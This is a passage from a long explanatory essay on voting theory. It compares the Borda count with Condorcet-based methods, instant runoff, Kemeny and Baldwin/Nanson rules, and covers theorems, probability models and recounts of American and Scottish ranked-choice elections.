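| A | 31 | 39 | 11 | 101 |
| B | 39 | 31 | 11 | 109 |
| C | 11 | 11 | 59 | 33 |

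A and B have eleven last places each. B has eight more first places and A has eight more second places, so B's lead is 8(w₁ − w₂). B therefore beats A under any weights that give first place more points than second.

*Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes* (Saari, 1999) gives an 18-voter example in which the candidate who wins every head-to-head contest cannot win on points. Three voters rank A, B, C; five rank A, C, B; six rank B, A, C; one ranks B, C, A; and three rank C, B, A. B beats both A and C by 10 to 8. But A and B each have six second places, while A has eight first places and four last places to B's seven and five. A therefore scores higher than B on any scale that gives more points for first place than for last.

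Peter Fishburn proved in 1974 that for any m ≥ 3 alternatives, there is a profile in which at least m − 2 of them finish ahead of the Condorcet winner under every scoring rule. With ten alternatives, the one that wins all nine of its head-to-head contests can come ninth.

### Whether a cycle should cancel out

Donald Saari, a mathematician and a leading defender of the Borda count, argues that B is the right winner of Condorcet's election. He divides the 81 voters into three groups:

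| Group | Ballots |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 rank A, B, C; 10 rank B, C, A; 10 rank C, A, B |
| 2 | 1 ranks A, C, B; 1 ranks C, B, A; 1 ranks B, A, C |
| 3 | 20 rank A, B, C; 28 rank B, A, C |

In each of the first two groups, every candidate has equal numbers of first, second and third places. Saari concludes that these ballots favour nobody and should cancel out. Cancelling them leaves only the third group, in which B beats A by 28 to 20.

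Head to head, however, the first two groups together favor A over B. The first prefers A by 20 to 10 and the second prefers B by 2 to 1, which gives A a net nine votes. This turns B's lead of eight in the third group into a lead of one for A overall. Any method that always elects the Condorcet winner must choose B from the third group alone and A from all 81 voters. The example therefore also proves Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki's theorem that no such method can always keep its winner when a cyclic group joins the electorate.

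Saari makes the idea of cancelling precise by splitting any three-candidate profile into parts. One part affects only head-to-head contests, another affects only scoring rules other than the Borda count, and on a third all these methods agree. In Condorcet's example, the cyclic part adds 6⅓ votes to A's lead over B, to B's lead over C and to C's lead over A. Without that part, B leads A by 5⅓, A leads C by 45⅓ and B leads C by 50⅔. The first two leads add up to the third, and each lead is two thirds of the corresponding gap in Borda points (8, 68 and 76).

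Saari removes the cyclic part mainly because head-to-head counts lose information about the ballots. Suppose three voters rank A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, which produces a cycle of 2-to-1 majorities. Four other sets of three voters would produce the same counts, but each includes at least one voter whose own preferences run in a circle. In three of these sets, two voters have opposite rankings and the third prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A cycle is a natural result for all four sets, but Saari argues that majority voting wrongly treats the original three rankings the same way.

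This argument also counts against the Borda count. Borda totals are sums of the same head-to-head votes, so the Borda count cannot tell the five sets apart either and gives a three-way tie for all of them. The loss of information alone therefore cannot explain why a tie is better than a cycle. Saari also needs the judgement that equal numbers of first, second and third places make a group neutral.

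The philosopher Mathias Risse, in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*, denies that both sides must start from that judgement. He accepts that two exactly opposite rankings can cancel, because removing them takes one vote from each side of every head-to-head contest. Removing a cyclic trio takes two votes from one side and one from the other. Someone who wants to measure how highly voters place each alternative will consider the trio neutral, but someone who wants the order that agrees with the most head-to-head preferences will not. Risse thinks both aims are reasonable and neither side has an argument that should convince the other.

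Risse also answers the point about circular preferences. He argues that no voter has them if every voter has submitted a ranking, and that the Borda count is not defined for voters who do. Saari (2006), in *Which is better*, replies that the count can be defined for such voters by adding up their head-to-head votes, and that their votes then cancel. This corrects Risse's second claim but does not refute the first. Saari also complains that Risse's use of "reasonable" has little substance.

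Saari also objects that, under the method Risse defends, one additional voter among 17,000 can move an alternative from first place to last. Risse replies that small changes can always be decisive in majority voting. The Borda count is less prone to such jumps. One new ballot can change the gap between two totals by at most m − 1 points, so an alternative can fall from first to last only if all the totals were already nearly equal.

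B's victory in Condorcet's example is acceptable if a committee wants an order that reflects typical placement. But Saari's cancellation gives little help to a committee that has to defend its decision against a majority that prefers one particular rival, since 41 of the 81 voters would still rather have A than B.

### When an alternative drops out

If C withdraws from Condorcet's election, A beats B by 41 to 40. C was last under every scoring rule that distinguishes first place from last, yet its presence decided the winner. With only two candidates left, every scoring rule is a majority vote, so the result reverses under any weights that put B ahead in the full election.

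The removal of a hopeless alternative can even reverse the whole order of the others. Suppose seven voters rank four alternatives:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | c | b | a | d |
| 2 | b | a | d | c |
| 2 | a | d | c | b |

With points of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the Borda totals are 13 for a, 12 for b, 11 for c and 6 for d. All seven voters prefer a to d. But if we remove d from the ballots and use points of 2, 1 and 0, the order of the other three reverses, with 8 for c, 7 for b and 6 for a.

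The order changes because each total counts the votes an alternative wins in head-to-head comparisons. Alternative a had seven votes against d, b had five and c had three, so removing d lowers a's total the most and c's the least. Maskin's weakened independence condition allows the reversal because some ballots ranked d between other alternatives.

Michael Dummett, whom Risse quotes, defended this kind of sensitivity, arguing that the Borda count roughly measures how strongly a voter prefers one option to another by the number of options in between, and that a longer list makes the measure less crude. That defence works best when the extra options are spread fairly evenly over the range of opinion. Here d is below a on every ballot, but above b on two and above c on four, so adding d widens a's lead over b and c even though no voter has changed their mind about them.

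Changing the weights does not solve the problem. Saari (2008), in *Mathematics and Voting*, describes a 30-person department voting on four job candidates. Under plurality, A has 9 votes, B 8, C 7 and D 6. If C accepts another job, two of C's supporters move to B and five to D, and the order becomes D, B, A. If any one or two of the four candidates drop out, the plurality order of the rest reverses. The Borda count gives D 58 points, C 54, B 41 and A 27, the same order as in the head-to-head contests.

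The Borda count does well in this example because it allows fewer kinds of inconsistency than other scoring rules. With three candidates, there are 27 combinations of results for the three head-to-head contests, including ties, and 13 possible orders of all three candidates. Saari proved that all 351 pairings of a combination with an order can occur under any scoring rule except the Borda count, which excludes some, such as those in which a Condorcet loser comes first. With more candidates, plurality still allows every possible combination of orders for the different subsets. Any inconsistency that can occur when the Borda count is used for every subset can also occur under other weights, and giving up its equal steps allows additional ones.

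### How near-copies change the result

In the earlier example with 45 and 55 voters, adding a slightly worse copy of x was enough to put x ahead of y. If everyone ranks a copy immediately below x, the Borda lead of x over y grows by the number of voters who prefer x to y. Each further copy adds the same amount, so with enough copies x overtakes any rival that at least one voter ranks below x.

For example, if 60 voters prefer y to x and 40 prefer x to y, y wins by 60 to 40. Adding one copy of x to the ballot gives x 140 points and y 120. With q copies, x needs the support of just over 1/(q + 2) of the voters to beat y, which is a third with one copy and a tenth with eight. This gives x's supporters a reason to nominate extra candidates.

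The advantage depends on voters agreeing that x is better than its copy. In the example with one copy, x wins only if more than 80 of the 100 voters rank it above the copy. If voters on both sides split evenly between x and the copy, those two get 90 points each and y wins with 120. Under plurality, a copy that every voter ranks below x makes no difference because it gets no first places, but a copy that splits x's supporters can make x lose.

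With three candidates, one can calculate the share of voters who must prefer x to y for x to finish ahead of y:

| Weight for second place | Everyone puts x above its copy | Voters divide evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plurality) | 50% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 43% | 58% |
| 0.5 (Borda) | 33% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 42% |

Without the copy, the share would be 50% in every row. If s is the weight for second place, the share is (1 − s)/(2 − s) for an agreed copy and (2 − s)/3 for an even division. The first equals 50% only when s is 0 and the second only when s is ½, so no value of s protects against both. On moderately top-heavy scales, with s between 0 and ½, an agreed copy helps x and evenly divided support hurts it.

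Copies also show how badly a scoring rule can serve voters in the worst case. In one model, voters and alternatives are points in a space, and each voter's loss is the distance to the winner. A rule's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the total loss from its winner to the total loss from the best alternative. If the m alternatives are y, x and m − 2 copies of x, then x can win the Borda count when just over 1/m of the voters prefer it to y. If those voters are about midway between x and y, and everyone else is at y, the total loss from electing x is almost 2m − 1 times the loss from electing y, or almost 19 times with ten alternatives. Elliot Anshelevich, Onkar Bhardwaj and John Postl proved in 2015 that the distortion of both the Borda count and plurality is exactly 2m − 1. Piotr Skowron and Edith Elkind later showed that the distortion of every scoring rule grows without limit as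 the number of alternatives rises. Copeland's rule keeps distortion to 5, and newer methods that also use only rankings keep it to 3, the lowest limit that any such method can guarantee without a random element. If each voter instead has a fixed amount of utility to divide among the alternatives, the Borda count's distortion has no limit at all, because its winner may have no first places and be worth nothing to anyone.

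### How many orders one set of ballots can produce

In Condorcet's example, every sensible scale puts B ahead of A. Other profiles have the opposite problem, because the choice of weights determines nearly everything. Saari gives one with 11 voters: three rank A, B, C; two rank A, C, B; two rank B, C, A; and four rank C, B, A. If second place is worth s and first place 1, the totals are 5 for A, 2 + 7s for B and 4 + 4s for C. The order changes three times as s rises:

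| Weight for second place | Order |
|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | A, C, B |
| 0.25 to 0.43 | C, A, B |
| 0.43 to 0.67 | C, B, A |
| Above 0.67 | B, C, A |

Every candidate wins on some scale, and A and B each come last on some scale. Four is the largest possible number of strict orders as s varies with three candidates, because each total changes at a constant rate and any two totals can therefore cross only once. The three pairs of candidates give at most three crossings, which separate at most four orders.

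For m alternatives, Saari proved that the maximum number of strict orders is

m! − (m − 1)! = (m − 1) × (m − 1)!,

and that some profile reaches it. Of the m! possible orders, the weights can therefore produce all but a fraction 1/m. That is four out of six with three alternatives and 3,265,920 out of 3,628,800 with ten. With four or more alternatives, there are profiles in which every alternative can finish in every place, depending on the weights.

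These figures are maximums, and actual ballots may allow far fewer orders. The maximum for eight alternatives is 35,280, but in the nano-electrotechnology survey the cumulative counts fix the order of 18 of the 28 pairs, so varying the weights can produce at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, strict orders. Ruling out scales with larger steps at the bottom leaves four pairs undecided and at most 16 orders. The theorem does not show that all orders are arbitrary, but it is a reason to check the published counts in this way before trusting an order.

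### What other methods give up

As Barnett points out, point totals always fall into a consistent order, so a scoring rule never has to resolve a majority cycle. Methods that start from head-to-head majorities do have to resolve such cycles. John Kemeny's method does this by taking each possible order, counting the voters who agree with it on each pair of alternatives, and adding these counts over all pairs. It then chooses the order with the highest total. Risse defends this choice as the proper extension of majority rule to more than two alternatives.

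In the seven-voter example, c beats b and b beats a, both by 5 to 2, but a beats c by 4 to 3. Kemeny's method chooses c, b, a, d, with 28 agreements out of a possible 42. If d drops out, the order of the rest stays the same. This holds whenever the last alternative in a unique Kemeny order drops out. If a different order of the remaining alternatives had more agreements, putting the last alternative back at the bottom would give a better full order than Kemeny's.

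A Condorcet winner still beats everyone left when other candidates withdraw, so a method that always elects Condorcet winners will still elect that candidate. This protection doesn't extend to cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Whichever candidate wins would lose to one of the others if the third withdrew.

Kemeny's method also requires a lot of computation for long lists, because the number of possible orders grows quickly and the problem is NP-hard. It is easy to compute for an eight-item survey, which has only 40,320 possible orders, but can be difficult with hundreds of items. *Ranked pairs*, another method based on majorities, is much easier to compute. It accepts the majorities from largest to smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle with those already accepted. In the seven-voter example it also gives c, b, a, d.

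Methods that always elect Condorcet winners cannot satisfy Young's consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces a short proof by William Zwicker. In one district, two voters rank A, B, C, two rank B, C, A and two rank C, A, B. In another, one voter ranks A, B, C and two rank B, A, C. B is the Condorcet winner of the second district. If B is also among the winners of the first, consistency requires B to win the combined election, but A wins it by beating both opponents 5 to 4. So B cannot be among the first district's winners. Similar second districts rule out A and C, which leaves the first district with no winner.

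Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that, with four or more candidates, every method that always elects Condorcet winners violates *participation*, the guarantee that voters cannot get a worse result by voting honestly than by staying home. Scoring rules satisfy participation, apart from complications with ties. A ballot that ranks x above y gives x at least as many points as y, so it cannot turn a lead for x into a lead for y.

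Instant-runoff voting eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, transfers those ballots to their next choices and repeats until someone has a majority. It elects A in Condorcet's example, because ten of the eleven voters who rank C first prefer A to B. But it can eliminate a Condorcet winner. In the earlier election with 37 voters, C is both the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner, but is eliminated first because it has only six first places, and B wins.

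Under instant-runoff voting, a candidate can also lose by gaining support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with 17 voters, of whom six rank A, B, C; five rank C, A, B; four rank B, C, A; and two rank B, A, C. C is eliminated first, and A beats B by 11 to 6. If the last two voters move A to the top, B is eliminated first instead, and C beats A by 9 to 8. Voters can also get a worse result by voting than by staying home. In another example, four of 11 voters rank A, B, C; three rank B, C, A; one ranks C, A, B; and three rank C, B, A. B is eliminated first, and C wins. If two of the four who put A first had stayed home, A would have been eliminated first and B, whom they prefer to C, would have won.

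What instant-runoff voting offers in return is protection against copies, since votes for an eliminated copy pass to the original. The following table compares the methods, including two that repeatedly eliminate candidates by their Borda totals:

| Method | Always elects a Condorcet winner | Copies cannot change the result | Moving up never hurts | Voting never hurts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | No | No | Yes | Yes |
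| Kemeny | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ranked pairs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Instant runoff | No | Yes | No | No |
| Baldwin and Nanson | Yes | No | No | No |

Ranked pairs has the most yeses, but how much each column matters depends on the setting. Organisers of a public election have reason to worry about copies, since parties choose whom to nominate. A committee that fixes its list in advance and collects rankings from several separate groups may care more about consistency in Young's sense, which, of these methods, only the Borda count satisfies.

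### Eliminating alternatives by their Borda totals

The Baldwin and Nanson rules use Borda scoring but are meant to elect the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. The Baldwin rule repeatedly removes the alternative with the lowest Borda total, recalculating the totals after each removal. The Nanson rule instead removes every alternative whose total is at or below the average. Goto and Nakada (2026), in *Recursive Borda Aggregation*, also study an intermediate version, the strict Nanson rule, which removes only those below the average.

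All three elect a Condorcet winner if there is one. Its Borda total is always above the average, so it survives the first round, and it survives later rounds because it still beats everyone who remains. In Condorcet's example the average is 81 points, so C is eliminated with 33, and A then beats B by 41 to 40. In the seven-voter example, d is eliminated first. The Baldwin rule then removes a, and c beats b.

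Goto and Nakada derive these rules by applying Young's axioms to each elimination. Their *Bottom Consistency* requires only that the choice of whom to remove next be consistent when two groups of voters combine. *Bottom Independence* requires the remaining alternatives to be ranked as if the removed ones had never stood. They also weaken faithfulness to require only that, with a single voter, the method keep that voter's first choice through the first round. The guarantee for Condorcet winners then follows from the axioms and need not be assumed. Goto and Nakada credit Smith with showing in 1973 that, among elimination methods based on scoring rules, the Borda score has a unique place in securing this guarantee.

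The price is full consistency, which Goto and Nakada prove that no rule of this kind can satisfy. Candidates can also lose by moving up. Suppose 11 voters cast these ballots under the Baldwin rule:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | B | C |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | B | A | C |

The Borda totals are 11 for A, 12 for B and 10 for C. C goes out, and A beats B by 6 to 5. If the last three voters move A above B, the totals become 14, 9 and 10. B now goes out, and C beats A by 6 to 5. On the original ballots, the elimination threshold also changes the winner. The average total is 11, so the Nanson rule removes A and C together and elects B, while the strict Nanson rule elects A, as the Baldwin rule does.

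Ties also cause difficulty, because when several candidates tie for elimination, the choice of which to remove can change the rest of the count. Goto and Nakada cite work by Boehmer and colleagues showing that it is generally NP-hard to determine whether a given candidate can win under elimination rules of this family, including the Baldwin rule. The University of Melbourne and the city of Marquette, Michigan, have used such rules in elections. Marquette repealed its ordinance in 1933 because the count was so complex.

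For a published survey, the main obstacle is that recalculating the totals after the first round requires either the ballots or a table of head-to-head results. The first round alone can still rule out some options. In the nano-electrotechnology survey, the average total is 2,065.5, and only Sensors, Fabrication tools and Nano-electromechanical systems are above it. If one of the eight technologies would beat all the others head to head, it must be one of those three.

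## How often totals mislead in simulated and real ballots

A counterexample proves that a method can fail, but not how often it does. Researchers estimate the frequency by generating random ballots and counting the failures, or by recounting ballots from real elections under other rules.

### Two models of random voters

The usual model, *impartial culture*, assumes that each voter independently picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. With three candidates, there are six possible rankings. A related model, *impartial anonymous culture*, makes every profile equally likely, where a profile records only how many voters cast each ranking. A profile in which all the voters agree is then as likely as one that divides them equally among the six rankings. Under impartial culture, complete agreement is practically impossible in a large electorate.

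The die model is simple enough for exact calculation. Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025), in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*, cite a formula from 1952 for the chance that one of three candidates is a Condorcet winner. Candidate A comes first or last in four of the six rankings, and then has the same result against B as against C. In the other two rankings, A beats one and loses to the other. The correlation between A's two margins is therefore (4 − 2)/6, or ⅓. In a very large electorate the margins are normally distributed, and the chance that both are positive is

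¼ + arcsin(⅓)/(2π) ≈ 0.304.

At most one of the three candidates can be the Condorcet winner, so the chance that there is one is three times this, or 91.2%. If every profile is equally likely, the chance is 15/16, or 93.8%. Wilson and Pritchard (2012) confirm this long-known result in *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis*.

Neither model describes real voters well. McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?*, point out that the die model makes elections extremely close, because each ranking appears almost as often as any other, and they treat it as a worst case. If 188,583 people voted by rolling dice, the gap between two candidates' first-place votes would have a standard deviation of about 355 votes. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, report 188,583 ballots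 in Alaska's August 2022 special election for the US House, where Mary Peltola led Sarah Palin by 16,825 first-place votes, or about 47 of those standard deviations.

### What random ballots predict

Wilson and Pritchard give exact results for three candidates and a very large electorate when every profile is equally likely. William Gehrlein and Dominique Lepelley found several of these results earlier.

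| Weight for second place | Elects the Condorcet winner | Elects the Condorcet loser |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plurality) | 88.1% | 2.8% |
| 0.372 | 92.5% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 (Borda) | 91.1% | 0% |
| 1 | 63.0% | 3.0% |

The percentages for Condorcet winners are based only on profiles that have one, while those for Condorcet losers are based on all profiles. A weight of 0.372 elects the Condorcet winner most often, but only 1.4 percentage points more often than the Borda count, and unlike the Borda count it does not guarantee that a Condorcet loser is never elected.

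Plurality does much worse under the die model, electing the Condorcet winner only 75.7% of the time. The Borda count's rate hardly changes, at 90.1%. A candidate with a large lead wins under almost any weights. The die model removes such leads, so the result depends on how closely the points follow the head-to-head votes, and a candidate's Borda total is the sum of the votes they receive in those head-to-head contests.

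Lepelley, Pierron and Valognes calculated in 2000 how often a Condorcet loser wins, when there is one, under different weights for second place. Doi and Nakamura reprint their figures for three candidates and 101 voters. The rate is 4.7% under plurality, which gives second place no points. A weight of 0.2 removes most of these failures, lowering the rate to 1.3%. The rate falls to 0.1% at a weight of 0.4 and to zero at the Borda count, then rises to 4.5% when second place earns as much as first.

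In these models the choice of weights often decides the winner. Any two totals can cross only once as the weight for second place rises, so a candidate who leads when that weight is 0 and when it is 1 also leads at every weight in between. Wilson and Pritchard find that, when every profile is equally likely, one candidate leads at every weight in only 52.3% of elections. Plurality and the Borda count choose the same winner in 82.4%.

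### A recount of 421 American elections

Fox and Bruyns used the ballots from 421 ranked-choice elections in the United States between 2004 and 2023, from school board races to congressional races and presidential primaries. They dropped write-in candidates, who never had more than 1.6% of the first-place votes. They kept only the higher ranking if a voter listed a candidate twice, and only the candidates ranked above the tie if a voter gave two candidates the same rank.

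They then counted every election under five schemes. Three are the untreated, modified and averaged Borda counts, which differ only in how they score incomplete ballots. The other two are their top-heavy scales, the quadratic scale and the scale that halves at each place, both of which score blanks by averaging. In the table, a majority winner is a candidate with more than half the first-place votes, and the second column gives the number of elections used to calculate each rate.

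| Failure | Elections | Untreated | Modified | Averaged | Quadratic | Halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a majority winner | 228 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Misses a Condorcet winner | 419 | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.1% | 3.3% | 2.6% |
| Winner changes if some losers withdraw | 396 | 3.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| Some voters could gain by shortening their ballots | 421 | 46.6% | 0% | 22.3% | 17.8% | 12.1% |
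| Some voters could gain by moving a compromise candidate to the top | 421 | 10.0% | 20.4% | 13.8% | 16.6% | 17.6% |

The withdrawal test leaves out elections with more than ten candidates, because the program has to try every combination of losers.

The schemes fail to elect between 11 and 23 of the 419 Condorcet winners. The averaged Borda count misses 13 and the halving scale misses 11, a difference too small to justify preferring either. All five schemes choose the same winner in 384 elections, or 91%. The three that use averaging agree in nearly 96%, so the way blanks are scored causes more of the disagreement than the shape of the scale.

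Only the untreated count ever elects a Condorcet loser, and only in elections with two candidates. Fox and Bruyns report that this happened in 1.8% of the 420 elections that had a Condorcet loser. But 1.8% fits two failures among the 109 elections in which a majority ranked the same candidate last, while two failures among 420 would be 0.5%.

The rates for shortened ballots vary so widely because the benefit of leaving names off depends on the counting method. Naming only a favourite widens that candidate's lead over the next one most under the untreated count and less under averaging. Under the modified count, the lead stays at one point, so the voter gains nothing by leaving names off.

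Compromise rates, by contrast, are higher for the top-heavy scales, because a large step between first and second place makes moving a candidate to the top more valuable. Fox and Bruyns suggest that the modified count has the highest rate because it awards the fewest points, which leaves smaller margins to overcome.

Both rows count opportunities, found by assuming that the right group of voters knows how everyone else will vote and acts together while nobody responds. In the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 election, for example, 1,589 voters preferred Cam Gordon to the averaged count's winner but had a different favourite, and 950 of them would have had to move Gordon to the top for him to win. Those voters had several different favourites, and many had put Gordon third.

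### Three elections with a different winner

In Alaska's House District 6 in 2022, Sarah Vance, a Republican, faced two independents, Louis Flora and Ginger Bryant. Vance won with 52% of the first places. These are the ballots, with each voter's first choice on the left:

| First choice | No other name | Vance second | Flora second | Bryant second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vance | 3,907 | – | 735 | 318 |
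| Flora | 1,708 | 382 | – | 2,118 |
| Bryant | 125 | 41 | 185 | – |

The averaged Borda count elects Flora by 92.5 points, the only time in the 421 elections that it passes over a majority winner. Each candidate's total is the sum of their head-to-head votes. Vance gets 608 more votes than Flora in their own contest, but Flora gets 700.5 more votes against Bryant than Vance does, counting half a vote to each side when a ballot names neither. The difference is Flora's winning margin. Most of Flora's supporters who made a second choice put Bryant ahead of Vance, while most of Vance's put Flora ahead of Bryant.

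Vance would have stayed ahead if second place had been worth slightly less. If first place is worth 1 and last place 0, she wins whenever second place is worth less than about 0.47. With three candidates, second place is worth ⅓ on both the quadratic and halving scales, so she wins under either.

The modified count also elects Flora, partly for a different reason. Under this count, a ballot with only one name gives that candidate a single point, and 79% of Vance's supporters named nobody else, compared with 41% of Flora's. The untreated count, which favors single-name ballots, elects Vance.

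All five schemes change the winner of the 2021 Democratic primary for Queens borough president in New York. Donovan Richards had 80,491 first places, Elizabeth Crowley 80,299 and Jimmy Van Bramer 34,306. Richards also beats Crowley head to head, by 92,222 to 91,153, and is the Condorcet winner. But Crowley does better than Richards against Van Bramer, and under averaging she wins by 1,789.5 points.

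Top-heavy scales do not help here, because Crowley wins once second place is worth about 9% of the distance between last and first. The failure is mild, though. Her lead under averaging is less than a hundredth of a place per voter, and of the voters who ranked one above the other, only 50.3% preferred Richards. A committee that saw such totals in a survey would do best to call the two tied.

In the 2018 council election in San Leandro, California, Aguilar had 11,902 first places and Thomas had 11,358, but Thomas wins the untreated count by 30,286 points to 30,226. This happens even though they were the only two candidates, which ought to make every scoring rule a majority vote. The untreated count gives 2 points for first place and 1 for second, so a ballot with both names puts its first choice one point ahead, and a ballot with one name puts its only choice two points ahead. Aguilar led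 by 1,148 ballots among those with both names, a lead of 1,148 points. Thomas led by 604 among the others, a lead of 1,208 points, and so wins by 60.

This result has nothing to do with voters' preferences. The modified and averaged counts both elect Aguilar, and so does the untreated count if second place earns nothing.

### Comparison with instant runoff

Most of these elections used instant runoff, and in a few of them the point totals do better. Instant runoff eliminated the Condorcet winner in the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, and in the Alaska special election of August 2022. All five schemes that Fox and Bruyns tested elect the Condorcet winner in both elections.

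Overall, however, instant runoff has the better record. Fox and Bruyns quote a figure of 1.1% of Condorcet winners missed from Graham-Squire and McCune's study of 182 American elections. The two sets of elections overlap, but Graham-Squire and McCune included only elections in which nobody had a majority of first places. Theirs is the harder test because instant runoff cannot miss a majority winner.

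The recount contains 191 elections that had a Condorcet winner but no majority winner. Subtracting the majority winners that each scheme missed leaves 11 failures in these elections for the halving scale, 12 for the averaged Borda count and 20 for the modified count, or 5.8% to 10.5%. The gap is therefore wider on more comparable elections than the published rates suggest. A larger collection supports this conclusion. *BallotRank* (2026), which proposes a new voting method, reports that 536 of 538 American ranked-choice elections had a Condorcet winner and that instant runoff missed two of them.

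Fox and Bruyns still prefer points, because instant runoff has failures that a scoring rule cannot have. In 1.6% of the elections in the other study, the winner could have lost by moving up on some ballots, and in 1.1% a loser could have won by moving down. They argue that this can happen without any voter planning it. Support shifts during a campaign after debates, endorsements and scandals, and a candidate may win because they lost some support in the last week. Nobody can tell from the final ballots whether that happened.

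Top-heavy scales do not reliably elect the Condorcet winner either. In the 2008 election for county executive in Pierce County, Washington, the quadratic and halving scales both elect Shawn Bunney, who was ranked first on the most ballots. The three Borda counts elect Pat McCarthy, who was the Condorcet winner and won the actual election. All these comparisons assume that people would have filled in their ballots the same way if points had decided the result.

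### Why the recounts show fewer failures

In both simulations and recounts of real ballots, the Borda count usually elects the Condorcet winner, and moderately top-heavy weights do about as well. Condorcet losers almost never win except under plurality or other extreme weights. The rates differ, however. When every profile is equally likely, the Borda count misses 8.9% of Condorcet winners, nearly three times its rate in the American recount with averaging.

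Majorities of first places are not enough to explain this. With three candidates and all profiles equally likely, someone has a majority of first places in 56% of elections, close to the 54% in the recount. (In the die model, the share falls to zero as the electorate grows.) More importantly, real opinions have a pattern. If voters and candidates can be placed on a line from left to right, and voters prefer whoever is closer, some rankings never occur and the candidate nearest the median voter beats every other candidate head to head. Real elections only approximate this, but just two of the 421 had no Condorcet winner. In the random models, between 6% and 9% of elections have none, even with only three candidates.

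Short ballots also lower the measured rate. McCune and Wilson put the typical share of American voters who name only one candidate at 35%, and in the Alaska district it was 60%. If every voter named only one candidate, plurality, the averaged Borda count and head-to-head majorities would all give the same winner. Some failures may go unseen because the ballots leave out the preferences that would reveal them. The recount also includes elections with two candidates, in which most of the schemes cannot fail.

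Ballots from outside politics look more like the simulated ones. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) brings together many kinds of rankings, including sports results and rankings of cities. Only 86% of these have a Condorcet winner. When there is one, the Borda count and plurality each elect it 88% of the time, and instant runoff 94%. These rates vary widely by source. The Borda count's lowest is 77%, on Formula One results, while plurality falls to 46% on the rankings of cities.

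*BallotRank* finds a Condorcet winner in only 73.6% of 22,309 polls from a free online polling service. The polls that had one averaged nine options and 33 ballots, and with so few ballots some head-to-head contests are likely to end in a tie. When a committee asks a few dozen people to rank a long list, the chance of having no Condorcet winner is probably closer to the 26.4% in these polls than to the 3% for American elections.

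### Scottish local elections

Studies of elections usually record whether the right candidate won, but people who use a priority list also care about the order below first place. In *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025) developed two measures for whole rankings and applied them to 1,070 Scottish local elections.

To measure stability, they remove each candidate in turn and recount the ballots. They then count the swaps between adjacent candidates needed to turn the old order of the remaining candidates into the new one. The score is 1 minus the total number of swaps divided by the largest possible total. A score of 1 means that no removal changes the order of the remaining candidates, and 0 means that every removal reverses it.

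The second measure is how well the result respects majority preferences between pairs of candidates. For each pair, it calculates the share of voters who agree with the result's order, counting a ballot that names neither candidate as half a vote in agreement. M is the lowest of these shares. If M is at least ½, the result respects every majority and scores 1. Otherwise the score is M/(1 − M), which is 0 if the result contradicts a unanimous preference.

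The 2022 election in Renfrewshire's Ward 2 had five candidates, and all the rules Sana and colleagues tested put the same one first:

| Rule | Stability | Majority agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| One point for each of the top two places | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| One point for each of the top three places | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Plurality | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Single transferable vote | 0.73 | 0.44 |

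Five removals, each leaving four candidates, allow at most 30 swaps. The Borda count's score of 0.93 corresponds to two swaps. The single transferable vote, the multi-seat form of instant runoff that Scotland uses, scored 0.73, which corresponds to eight. A majority score of 0.44 means M is about 0.31, so for at least one pair of candidates, about 69% of voters wanted the opposite order.

Across the Scottish elections, the Borda count scored highest on both measures more often than any of the other four rules. It also did consistently well on simulated ballots from a model in which some candidates are stronger than others. Elections with more candidates tended to have more stable orders but more violations of majority preference.

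These results favour the Borda count for ranking a whole list, with some reservations. The majority score depends on a single pair of candidates, who may both be at the bottom. Sana and colleagues gave unranked candidates no points, as in the untreated count, and did not test the alternatives. They also note that the single transferable vote is meant to fill several seats in proportion to support. Turning its result into a ranking is somewhat artificial, and a large minority may deserve a seat even when a majority prefers someone else.

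*The Spoiler Effect in Multiwinner Ranked-Choice Elections* (Brubach, Jones and colleagues, 2026) looks only at who wins seats. It uses 999 of the Scottish elections, nearly all for three or four seats, and counts how many had a *spoiler*, a losing candidate whose removal changes the set of winners. Under the Borda count, the candidates with the highest totals win the seats.

| Method | Elections with a spoiler |
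|---|---|
| Borda, unranked candidates get the points for the next open place | 165 |
| Seats to the candidates with the most first places | 105 |
| Single transferable vote, Scottish version | 49 |
| Borda, unranked candidates get nothing | 44 |
| Single transferable vote, Meek's version | 24 |

Meek's version lowers the number of votes needed for a seat as ballots run out of names. The Borda count can be slightly less prone to spoilers than the method Scotland uses, or more than three times as prone, depending on how it scores blanks. Brubach and colleagues did not test averaging. They warn that a majority-based method such as the Borda count would give voters and parties different incentives, so their figures are a better guide to other proportional methods than to majority-based ones.

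The two treatments of blanks also produce spoilers in opposite ways. When unranked candidates get no points, the spoiler usually hurts a similar candidate. In 74% of cases, the voters who ranked the spoiler first preferred the candidate who would have won had the spoiler not run. When unranked candidates get the points for the next open place, the spoiler usually helps a similar candidate. In 94% of cases, the spoiler's supporters preferred the actual winner. Under this second treatment, with six candidates and 5 points for first place down to 0 for last, a ballot that names only A gives A 5 points and everyone else 4. If the voter adds a second name, the remaining four candidates drop to 3, which doubles A's lead over each of them.

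## How people rank when they know the points

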